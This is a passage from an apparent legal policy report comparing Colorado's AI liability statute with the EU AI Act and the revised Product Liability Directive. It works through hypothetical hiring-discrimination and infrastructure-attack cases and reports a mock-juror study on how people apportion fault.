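Section 6-1-1707 of the statute that the Colorado General Assembly passed contains the liability rules. Its first clause provides that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" in a suit under Colorado's discrimination laws if a covered tool materially influenced the decision. It is unclear how much this adds, because the statute also states twice that it creates no new private right of action, and the hiring provisions of the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act mainly bind employers, although they also reach anyone who aids or abets discrimination. Vendors will argue that the clause covers only suits that were already possible. Applicants can reply that the legislature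 would have had little reason to write detailed limits on developers' liability if applicants could rarely sue them. The applicants' reading seems more natural, but it fits poorly with the statement about new rights of action.

Under the second clause, the court assigns each deployer and developer its relative share of fault for the violation. A model developer that doesn't meet the definition of "developer" gets no share under this clause, even if the problem began in its model.

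The third clause protects claimants. It does not put any share of the liability on them unless existing law already does.

The fourth clause provides only that the section doesn't create joint and several liability, "except to the extent permitted under existing law". The section's heading includes the broader words "no joint and several liability", but if older law already lets applicants collect the full amount from one defendant, the clause doesn't clearly change that.

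Under the fifth clause, a developer is liable only to the extent that the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The use has to fit only one of those descriptions, so a developer whose advertising promises automatic rejections can be liable for them even if its contract forbids them. The sixth clause preserves the deployer's liability for its own acts, including its use of a tool for something the developer never intended.

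The seventh clause bans some indemnities. Suppose the vendor's standard contract requires the employer to cover any discrimination claim against the vendor, and applicants then win $400,000 from the vendor for its own part in the discrimination. The indemnity is void, so the vendor can't recover the money from the employer. The ban also stops employers from shifting their own liability to vendors. It exempts a vendor that supplied the required documents if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended. Both firms may still buy insurance.

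Firms can still shift the cost through prices. A full indemnity from a solvent employer would remove the vendor's reason to be careful, but a price rise doesn't, because the vendor still keeps any money it saves by discriminating less. It is less clear whether the ban covers a contract term that caps what the employer can claim from the vendor, since such a cap might have the "effect" of holding the vendor harmless.

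The last two clauses preserve other liability under state law. Under them, a defendant cannot defeat a discrimination claim by showing that it complied with the Act or that software influenced the decision.

The fault rule applies only to claims under state law. If the applicants in Case A sue under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, Colorado's rule does not divide the damages. One firm may also be unable to recover a share from the other under federal law, because the Supreme Court has refused to allow contribution under Title VII. Lawyers often bring state and federal claims in the same suit, and Colorado's statute does not specify how to divide a single award that covers both.

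### Case A under the rule

Suppose the applicants in Case A win their $1 million under Colorado law, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the employer and 40% on the vendor.

| Situation | Employer pays | Vendor pays | Applicants go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms can pay | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Vendor is insolvent, and each firm owes only its own share | $600,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
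| Vendor is insolvent, but older law allows joint and several liability | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| Employer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended | Probably $1 million | $0 | $0 |

If the vendor is insolvent, the fourth clause determines who bears $400,000 of the loss. Colorado's general statute on dividing damages usually limits each defendant to its own share, but it applies to deaths and to injuries to people or property. A court would have to decide whether losing a job to discrimination counts as such an injury. The applicants could also argue that the employer should owe the full loss because it made the decision, even if others were also at fault.

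For the last row, suppose the vendor sold the tool to recommend training courses to existing staff, and the employer used its scores to reject job applicants. The vendor owes nothing under the section, so the employer, as the only liable party left, should owe the whole $1 million, though the statute isn't explicit about this. An employer might argue that the vendor was still 40% at fault, perhaps because its instructions were vague, and that the employer should therefore owe only $600,000. The applicants would then lose $400,000 because the employer had misused the software. The sixth clause makes this perverse result unlikely. But that clause expressly covers unintended uses only if the developer supplied its documents, so the employer has a somewhat better argument when the vendor supplied none.

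Another problem arises if the applicants sue only the employer. The statute preserves the ordinary rules for adding parties to a lawsuit, but it doesn't say whether a court can assign fault to a vendor that isn't a party. If a court can, the applicants might win and still collect only 60% of their loss, so they would be wise to sue both firms from the start.

The meaning of "fault" is another difficulty. An applicant can win a disparate-impact claim without showing that anyone was careless, so the court may have to compare two firms' fault for a violation that doesn't require fault. The statute lists no factors for making this comparison. The employer could argue that it had no way to inspect the model, and the vendor could argue that the employer had the applicants' ages and never checked the results. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes what percentage of fault to assign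 to each firm.

### How predictable are the percentages?

Each percentage point of fault is worth $10,000 in Case A, so the result depends heavily on who finds the facts. Nguyen and colleagues' November 2026 study, in which some mock jurors blamed the AI system itself, gives some idea of how ordinary people assign these percentages.

The researchers recruited 199 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant judged two of four invented cases of unintentional harm. The four cases were a fake kidnapping that involved voice cloning, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leak of a confidential manuscript, and an AI system's deletion of business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI system, then divided it again with the AI system left out. In a third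 round, they learned a legal rule about who pays, while an on-screen calculator converted their percentages into dollars.

The participants were better at ranking the parties by fault than at measuring how much fault each had. When they thought one party had more of a duty and ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When they rated two parties the same on duty and ability, the shares of fault they assigned were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

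Three participants judging the manuscript case gave identical answers in the first round, assigning 40% of the fault to the deployer and 15% to the AI system. Once they could no longer blame the AI system, they assigned the deployer 55%, 47% and 30%. On a $1 million loss, the deployer would owe from $300,000 to $550,000, depending on whose answer applied. The researchers picked these three to illustrate different patterns, so they don't show the typical spread.

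Participants blamed the AI system in 37% to 40% of their answers on the manuscript and data-loss cases, where the deployer had contributed to the harm, but in only 10% to 16% on the other two. Some of that blame later moved to the victim. Colorado's third clause should protect job applicants from such a shift, unless existing law already reduces awards for a claimant's own fault.

Learning the legal rule changed few answers. Some rules have a threshold, such as one that makes a defendant liable for the entire loss once its fault reaches 51%. Among participants who learned of such a rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. When the rules were pooled, answers shifted slightly in the victim's favour, by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a statistically significant effect. One participant raised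 the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, and justified the change with an assumption that wasn't in the scenario.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help victims. Colorado's legislature declined to create such a rule in SB 26-189. The study is only indirect evidence about Colorado. It treated the developer and deployer as one company, so nobody had to divide fault between them, and none of its cases involved discrimination. Deliberation and argument from lawyers might narrow the range of answers, but the statute gives jurors or judges little guidance on what percentages to assign.

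### The rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and applicants' rights by 1 January 2027, and may clarify what "materially influence" means. That definition matters most for liability because the fault rule applies only if the tool materially influenced the decision.

Under an interim draft of 6 October 2026, the attorney general would presume material influence if the tool's output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The employer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its reviewer had independently examined substantial information about the applicant. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation.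 A careful recruiter who reaches the same conclusion as the tool would indeed trigger the presumption, but the employer has the records of what its recruiter did and the applicant doesn't, so it makes sense for the employer to produce them.

The draft would also let applicants see the final score or rank the tool assigned them. Crenshaw argues that this would expose proprietary models to competitors and fraudsters, and wants employers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. If enough applicants shared their scores and ages, they could start to look for evidence of an age disparity before a lawsuit forced either firm to hand over its data.

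Businesses also want more time. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding. At the public hearing on 26 October, technology and banking groups also complained about possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

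Consumer groups think the draft rules are too weak. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed joint comments that called the rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been challenging the 2024 Act in court since April 2026. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). By May, the plaintiffs had indicated that they might extend the suit to the new law, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon thought the US Justice Department might sue as well. Rice reports that the attorney general had said enforcement would wait until the rulemaking was over, so the pause could end soon after the final rules appear.

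A pause in the attorney general's enforcement doesn't stop job applicants from suing under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. Unless a court blocks the new statute itself, its fault rule could therefore apply to an applicant rejected in January 2027, even if the attorney general is not yet enforcing the rest of the statute.

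## What does the EU AI Act require of each party in the chain?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives each firm in the chain its own duties, backed by fines, and leaves compensation to other laws. Colorado's statute, by contrast, divides damages between developers and deployers but puts few duties on either. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers usually call the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act and postponed most of the duties that matter for hiring and lending.

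### Three layers

Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company that supplies an AI system or model under its own name is its provider, even if another firm developed it for the company or the company charges nothing for it. Individuals and organisations can both be deployers, but people who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes are not.

The Act uses "provider" for two of the three layers. In Case A, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the vendor is the provider of a hiring system, and the employer is the deployer. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that one company can hold several roles. A company that trains a model and sells its own chatbot is the provider of both, and it is also a deployer if its staff use the chatbot at work.

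The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also give vendors who plan to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, subject to protection for trade secrets. They don't have to give this information to the vendor's customers. Developers that release a model openly don't have to supply the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

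The duties for AI systems depend on their use. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices, that contain AI as a safety component.

*Regulating AI Agents* describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose chatbot also counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Colorado's condition about a chatbot's acceptable-use policy is easier to meet.

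### The timetable after the Omnibus

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models (models already on the market have until 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring, credit and other Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

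The Annex III duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. The delay applies to vendors, their suppliers and deployers.

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move. The National Law Review calls it a mistake to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause, which is right for model developers, since the Commission can now fine them. For employers and lenders, the Omnibus is close to a pause, although the Act's outright bans already apply, including one on most uses of AI to read emotions at work.

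Older systems also get a large exception. If a vendor lawfully puts a hiring tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. One sale before the deadline covers later copies of the same type and model, so an employer could buy such a tool in 2029 and use it without any high-risk duties. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and change little. The advantage may not last, because vendors update software often, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. The exception ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

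### What vendors and their customers must do

Once the high-risk duties apply, the vendor must make the system fit for its purpose, and the employer or bank that deploys it must use it properly. The European Commission's *Article 26* is the main source for the deployer duties below.

| | Vendor (provider) | Employer or bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Run a risk-management process throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, and suspend use if following them may endanger people's health, safety or rights |
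| Data | Check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and address them | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Records | Write technical documentation and instructions | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
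| Before use | Assess whether the system conforms to the Act, declare that it does, and register it | Tell affected workers and their representatives about a workplace system |
| During use | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents | Monitor the system, and report serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities |

Under the EU AI Act, a vendor can be in breach for failing to test for bias, whereas Colorado's law gives vendors a reason not to test. The EU Act also requires the vendor's instructions to cover, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

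For hiring and credit tools, the vendor does the conformity assessment itself, with no outside auditor. The documentation therefore matters, because a regulator can later compare it with what the vendor did.

Before using AI to judge whether a person is creditworthy, a bank must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. Public bodies must do the same for most high-risk systems. A private company that uses AI to screen job applicants generally doesn't have to, though a biased hiring tool can do similar damage.

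### The written agreement with suppliers

A vendor can't meet its duties without help from the company that trained the model. *Article 25* of the Act therefore requires a written agreement between the vendor of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. For a hiring tool, it might require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses in how the model reads CVs, let the vendor run its own tests, and give notice before replacing the model.

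The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies that need an agreement. It also allowed "providers and operators" to be fined for breaching this duty. A model developer is a provider, so it can apparently be fined. A company that only labels training data for the vendor may be neither a provider nor an operator, in which case it couldn't be fined for such a breach.

Article 25 has no equivalent of Colorado's "actual knowledge" exception for component makers. A model developer with thousands of online customers would need an agreement with each one that builds a high-risk system, which in practice probably means standard terms. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, may publish voluntary template terms. But Article 25 has no procedure for settling a dispute about what information is "necessary". A start-up that thinks the developer's terms promise too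 little information can accept them, complain to a regulator or look for another model.

Suppliers of open-source tools don't need a written agreement unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule would require a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights to make agreements with vendors it doesn't know.

### Systemic risk is the model developer's job

The Act has extra rules for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

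Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model has four further duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU, including risks from how people use the model.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

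Article 55 places these duties only on the model's provider, not on vendors or deployers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the model provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter names four risks that each of them must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test the model in realistic conditions, for example by connecting it to tools and letting it act over many steps. They must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty, and restrict or withhold the model if it isn't.

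A developer can use the code as evidence that it has met its legal duties, but the Commission can still find a breach. The recitals of the Omnibus state that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", contradicting *Regulating AI Agents*, which describes compliance with the code as creating such a presumption.

### Who enforces the duties

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

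National authorities supervise most vendors and deployers. The same maximum applies to breaches of the main high-risk duties, except that smaller firms face whichever figure is lower. A small vendor with €20 million in turnover could owe at most €600,000, while an employer with €2 billion could owe up to €60 million.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over systems as well as models. The office now has sole charge of a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter offices, copy records and order companies to preserve data. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

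These powers don't extend to outside deployers. If a model developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but a national authority would supervise the employer. If a separate vendor built the tool, a national authority would supervise the vendor too. A dispute over one tool could therefore involve the AI Office and authorities in two countries, each with part of the evidence. A national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate a company the AI Office supervises, but may wait four months for an answer.

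### Case A under the Act

Suppose Case A happens in the EU in 2028, with a tool the vendor launched that spring. The vendor never checked its tool for age bias, and the employer's untrained recruiters accepted every score. The vendor has probably broken its duty to look for bias, and the employer has broken its duty to assign competent people. Neither breach excuses the other firm, so regulators could fine both. The model developer had no specific duty to test how its model ranks job applicants. It would more likely face penalties if it had withheld information the vendor needed.

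The discrimination may also count as a "serious incident". That term covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and EU law bans age discrimination in hiring. If the employer identified such a breach, it would have to tell the vendor immediately and then the authorities, in effect reporting evidence against itself. The employer has to monitor the tool based on the vendor's instructions, so if those don't mention comparing results by age, it has little reason to do so.

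The employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and Article 86 of the Act lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Applicants can also complain to a regulator. A public body that enforces equality law can get the vendor's documentation through the regulator if its work requires it.

But the Act doesn't award the applicants any of the $1 million they lost. When the AI Office fines the provider of a system it supervises, for example, the money goes into the EU's general budget. Applicants who want compensation have to claim it under other laws.

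### Case B under the Act

In Case B, nearly all the relevant duties fall on the model developer. Suppose it sells a systemic-risk model in the EU and the attack happens there. The developer should have tested whether the model could help attack infrastructure, and reduced that risk. After the attack, it would have to report the incident to the AI Office. The code of practice sets a two-day deadline for an initial report if a model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems is separate, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025).

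The small firm might have no relevant duty. Its product isn't high-risk just because a customer can misuse it. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but not AI used to attack that infrastructure. The Act therefore doesn't require the firm to find out who its customers are. Article 26 wouldn't apply to the attacker either, because it covers only high-risk systems. Punishing the attacker is therefore a matter for criminal law.

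If the developer negligently skipped the tests and has $30 billion in annual turnover, the Commission could fine it up to $900 million, which is 900 times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. That is enough to influence a big company, and it comes closer to the economists' idea of making one firm pay the victims and another pay the state.

However, the maximum depends on the developer's turnover, not on the harm. A careless developer could face the same $900 million maximum even if no attack happened. A developer that did everything Article 55 requires would owe no fine, even after $2 billion in damage. The fine therefore gives developers much the same incentive as negligence law, which is to meet the required standard and no more. As in Case A, the Act doesn't give victims any of the money.

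### Can deployers do what the Act expects of them?

Critics say the Act requires too much of deployers. An employer has to monitor a system it didn't build, using information passed from the model developer through the vendor. Trade secrets can limit what the developer reveals, and Article 26 gives the employer no right to inspect the model or the vendor's technical documentation.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that disclosure doesn't solve the problem of responsibility scattered across many firms, because a model developer can't warn anyone about risks that arise only once the model is part of someone else's product. It also notes that in the United States, some software companies have pushed risk management onto users who had little practical control over it.

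Article 25 requires suppliers to help the vendor, but a small employer has little bargaining power and usually has to accept the vendor's terms. The Act has no equivalent of Colorado's ban on indemnities. The vendor also writes the instructions that the employer must follow. It could tell recruiters to reread every rejected CV, knowing that few will, and then blame the employer when something goes wrong. Many deployers don't realise that they have duties. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser who helps companies prepare for the Act describes deployers who think that compliance is "the vendor's job".

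The criticism is weaker for a simple hiring tool than for an AI agent. The employer in Case A can compare the ages of the people it rejected and hired, and see that it should stop using the tool, without knowing why the model favours younger applicants. An agent that distributes scarce housing aid, an example from *Regulating AI Agents*, is much harder to check. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no correct answer to compare its decisions with.

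The argument for separate duties is that each firm can prevent different failures. A model developer can test for dangerous abilities once for all its customers, but it can't train the recruiters at every company that uses a hiring tool. Separate duties also avoid the economists' problem with splitting damages, because each firm can be fined for its own breach, whatever the other firm pays.

The layered design also fits the finding by Laufer and colleagues that a weak safety requirement for the vendor alone can backfire, and that suitable requirements for both firms can leave both better off. For now, though, the Act's main safety duties bind only the model developer. These duties give some protection against an attack like the one in Case B but almost none to the applicants in Case A, who must wait for protection until December 2027, or longer if the employer uses an older tool.

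## Who must compensate victims under European law?

Fines under the AI Act don't go to victims, so anyone harmed by an AI system in Europe must seek compensation under another law. The European Commission proposed two such laws in September 2022. One makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The other would have made it easier to sue anyone whose carelessness with AI caused harm, but the Commission withdrew it in October 2025. Victims depend on older laws for losses that product liability doesn't cover, and many of those laws differ from country to country.

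### Who counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, a point American courts still argue about. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts, class the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the Directive doesn't cover a dangerous recipe in an e-book. Bad advice from a chatbot is harder to classify, because the chatbot is software but the harm comes from what it writes.

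A general-purpose model is software, and it becomes a component when a vendor builds it into a product, although the recitals don't mention providers of such models. If a defect in the model makes the product defective, the model developer and the vendor are both liable. If the developer is outside the EU, as many are, the injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

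People who give away open-source software outside any commercial activity are not liable for its defects. If a vendor builds such software into a commercial product, only the vendor is liable for the software's defects. A company that publishes a model's weights for free to attract paying customers might not qualify for this exemption, since a free product can still be commercial.

Suppose a health app tells a user to take a dangerous dose of medicine, and the user suffers €100,000 in losses. If the app and the AI model inside it are both defective, the firms that made them are jointly and severally liable, so the user can recover the full amount from either one. The firm that pays can then seek a share from the other under national law. Neither firm can use its terms of service to limit what it owes the user.

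A small software company can, however, get the manufacturer that uses its component to give up the right to seek a share of the compensation from it. This would help a start-up that supplies software to a carmaker, but not a small vendor that builds on a large developer's model, because the vendor makes the finished product.

A business that only uses an AI system is generally not liable under the Directive. If a hospital buys a defective diagnostic tool, an injured patient can claim against the toolmaker under the Directive but must rely on national law to sue the hospital. A business does count as a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use, sells another company's tool under its own brand, or substantially modifies a system and then puts it into service. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people but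 not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan leaves such losses with its customers, which the Directive doesn't prevent.

### What the injured person must prove

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it keeps learning after its release. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A model developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that nobody predicted a particular output.

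A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must keep the order necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean writing a new summary instead of handing over millions of lines of logs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, calls these disclosure rules a significant change for countries where litigants have had little access to each other's documents.

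This duty binds only the parties to the lawsuit. If the app's user sues only the vendor, the model developer may not have to produce its test results, so it makes sense to sue both.

Courts must also presume some things in the claimant's favour, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

| What happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
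| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

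The last row should matter most for AI. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove causation. The claimant must argue that proving causation is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove the difficulty. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Their wording might be unlawful, since countries generally may not give claimants more protection than the Directive does.

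**Breaches of the AI Act.** A breach of the AI Act could trigger the presumption in the second row. The recitals don't mention the AI Act and give the EU's general product safety law as an example of such safety rules, but they also include a legal requirement that a product be able to record its own operation. If a surgical robot lacks the logging the AI Act requires and injures a patient, the court should presume that the robot was defective. The patient would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, or use one of the other presumptions.

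The safety rule must also be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A vendor's failure to make its system accurate enough might count, but a failure to register it probably wouldn't. A model developer's duties on systemic risk may not be product safety requirements. The AI Act's main high-risk duties haven't started yet, so a claimant has no breach of them to prove. If a deployer breaks the Act by leaving a tool to untrained staff, that is little evidence that the tool was defective.

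A manufacturer usually has a defence if the defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software or updates under its control, or from a missing safety update. A component maker, such as a model developer, has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the vendor's instructions. The component maker's defence resembles DuPont's in the jaw-implant case.

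A more controversial defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If a developer keeps control of its model and researchers later find a way to detect the defect, the defence probably won't cover harm the model causes after that. Countries can remove this defence, within limits. Finland has long excluded it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany is keeping it for most products.

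### Does a lost job or a refused loan count?

The Directive covers three kinds of damage:

- Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work.
- Destruction or corruption of data, unless someone uses the data for work.

Victims can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. National law determines whether they also get money for pain and suffering. Only people, not companies or public bodies, can claim for their own losses. According to the recitals, purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

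The applicants in Case A therefore can't recover their $1 million under the Directive. They lost wages because of discrimination, not because of an injury. Someone who is denied a loan can't recover under the Directive either, even if they lose a house as a result.

An applicant who became clinically depressed after the rejection could try to claim for treatment and for income lost through illness, because the law covers that kind of damage. But they would have to prove that the hiring tool was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which may be hard because rejection is an ordinary risk of applying for a job. Even if they won, they wouldn't recover the wages the job would have paid.

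### The attack on infrastructure

Suppose Case B happens in the EU. As in the American example, the attack destroys €600 million of a power company's equipment and costs other businesses €1.4 billion in sales. It also kills 30 people, and individuals and a city suffer further losses:

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it if the product was defective? |
|---|---|
| 30 deaths | Yes |
| €40 million of damage to people's homes and belongings | Yes |
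| €600 million of the power company's equipment | No |
| €1.4 billion in lost sales | No |
| €10 million the city spent on emergency shelters | No |

The Directive covers only about 2% of the €2.05 billion in this table, along with the losses resulting from the deaths. Public bodies can sue under the Directive only by taking over victims' claims. A public health insurer can do this if it paid for the victims' treatment and national law transfers their claims to it.

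The bereaved families and homeowners would still have to prove that the product was defective, and whether they could is an open question. The European test is more helpful to them than the American consumer-expectations test because it depends on what the public can expect, not on what the attacker expected. The model developer could reply that courts consider reasonably foreseeable use, and that attacking a power grid is not a reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals extend foreseeable use to some misuse, but their examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. The families could answer that the developer knew about this danger and that the public can expect a model to refuse such requests. If the model only explained how to carry out the attack, the developer could also argue that it had supplied information and not a defective product.

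If the families did prove that a defect caused the deaths, the attacker's crime wouldn't reduce what the firms owe. Under the Directive, liability isn't reduced when a third party contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw in a product. If the attacker got in through a flaw in the power company's control software, the families could also sue the company that made the software, and they might find that defect easier to prove.

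The new directive bars countries from capping total liability. The 1985 directive let them limit a producer's liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, as long as the limit was at least 70 million ecus (the euro's predecessor). If the liable firms go bankrupt, countries may compensate victims from a special fund, preferably without using taxpayers' money.

### Which countries are ready

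The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the start date, which was a day later in the original text. Products on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules, so a claim over an older AI product may still depend on whether software counts as a product.

Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve countries had draft laws, including Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, which were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Austria has since published a draft and consulted on it until 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December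 that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

Delay matters because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country puts it into national law. Courts in a country that misses the deadline would have to interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as they could. An injured person who lost compensation because of the delay might have to sue the government for it.

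### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made existing fault-based claims easier to prove, without creating new ones. Any victim, including a company, could have relied on it for any kind of damage that national law compensates.

Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit and sometimes when the claimant was suing someone else. The court would have presumed that a defendant who disobeyed had broken the duty in question.

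The proposal would also have had courts presume part of the causal link in some cases. Suppose a factory ignores an instruction to keep people away from a robot, and the robot hits a visitor. The visitor would have had to prove that the factory broke a duty meant to prevent such injuries and that the robot's movement caused the injury. If it was reasonably likely that this breach had influenced the movement, the court would have presumed that it had. For systems that aren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

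The presumption might have helped some applicants in Case A, but the Commission excluded cases where a person decides after getting advice from an AI system. It reasoned that AI does not make causation harder to prove in those cases. An applicant could have used the presumption if the tool rejected them automatically, but not if a recruiter rejected them after reading a low score. That distinction makes little sense if the recruiter accepts nearly every score.

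The proposal had few strong defenders by 2025. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. According to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, Parliament's consumer protection committee also called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025.

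In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, and the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak said it should cover testing and development. In an interview in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute described MEPs' concern that European businesses lack protection when big AI companies' experiments go wrong. The revised Product Liability Directive would rarely help those businesses, since they can't claim under it and a model in testing may not have reached the market.

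The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument against more safety rules, but it isn't an answer to the complaint about compensation.

### What national and discrimination law leaves to claimants

Without the second directive, claimants who can't use product liability mostly have to prove fault under national law. The Commission warned in its 2022 proposal that this could be excessively difficult, because claimants may have to trace the damage back through an opaque AI system to a person's mistake. The law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies, and some countries reverse the burden of proof or impose strict liability for certain activities.

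In Case B, the power company could sue the model developer for its €600 million of equipment if it could prove carelessness. The businesses that lost only sales would have a better chance of compensation in France, whose general fault rule can cover purely financial loss, than in Germany, whose rule usually doesn't.

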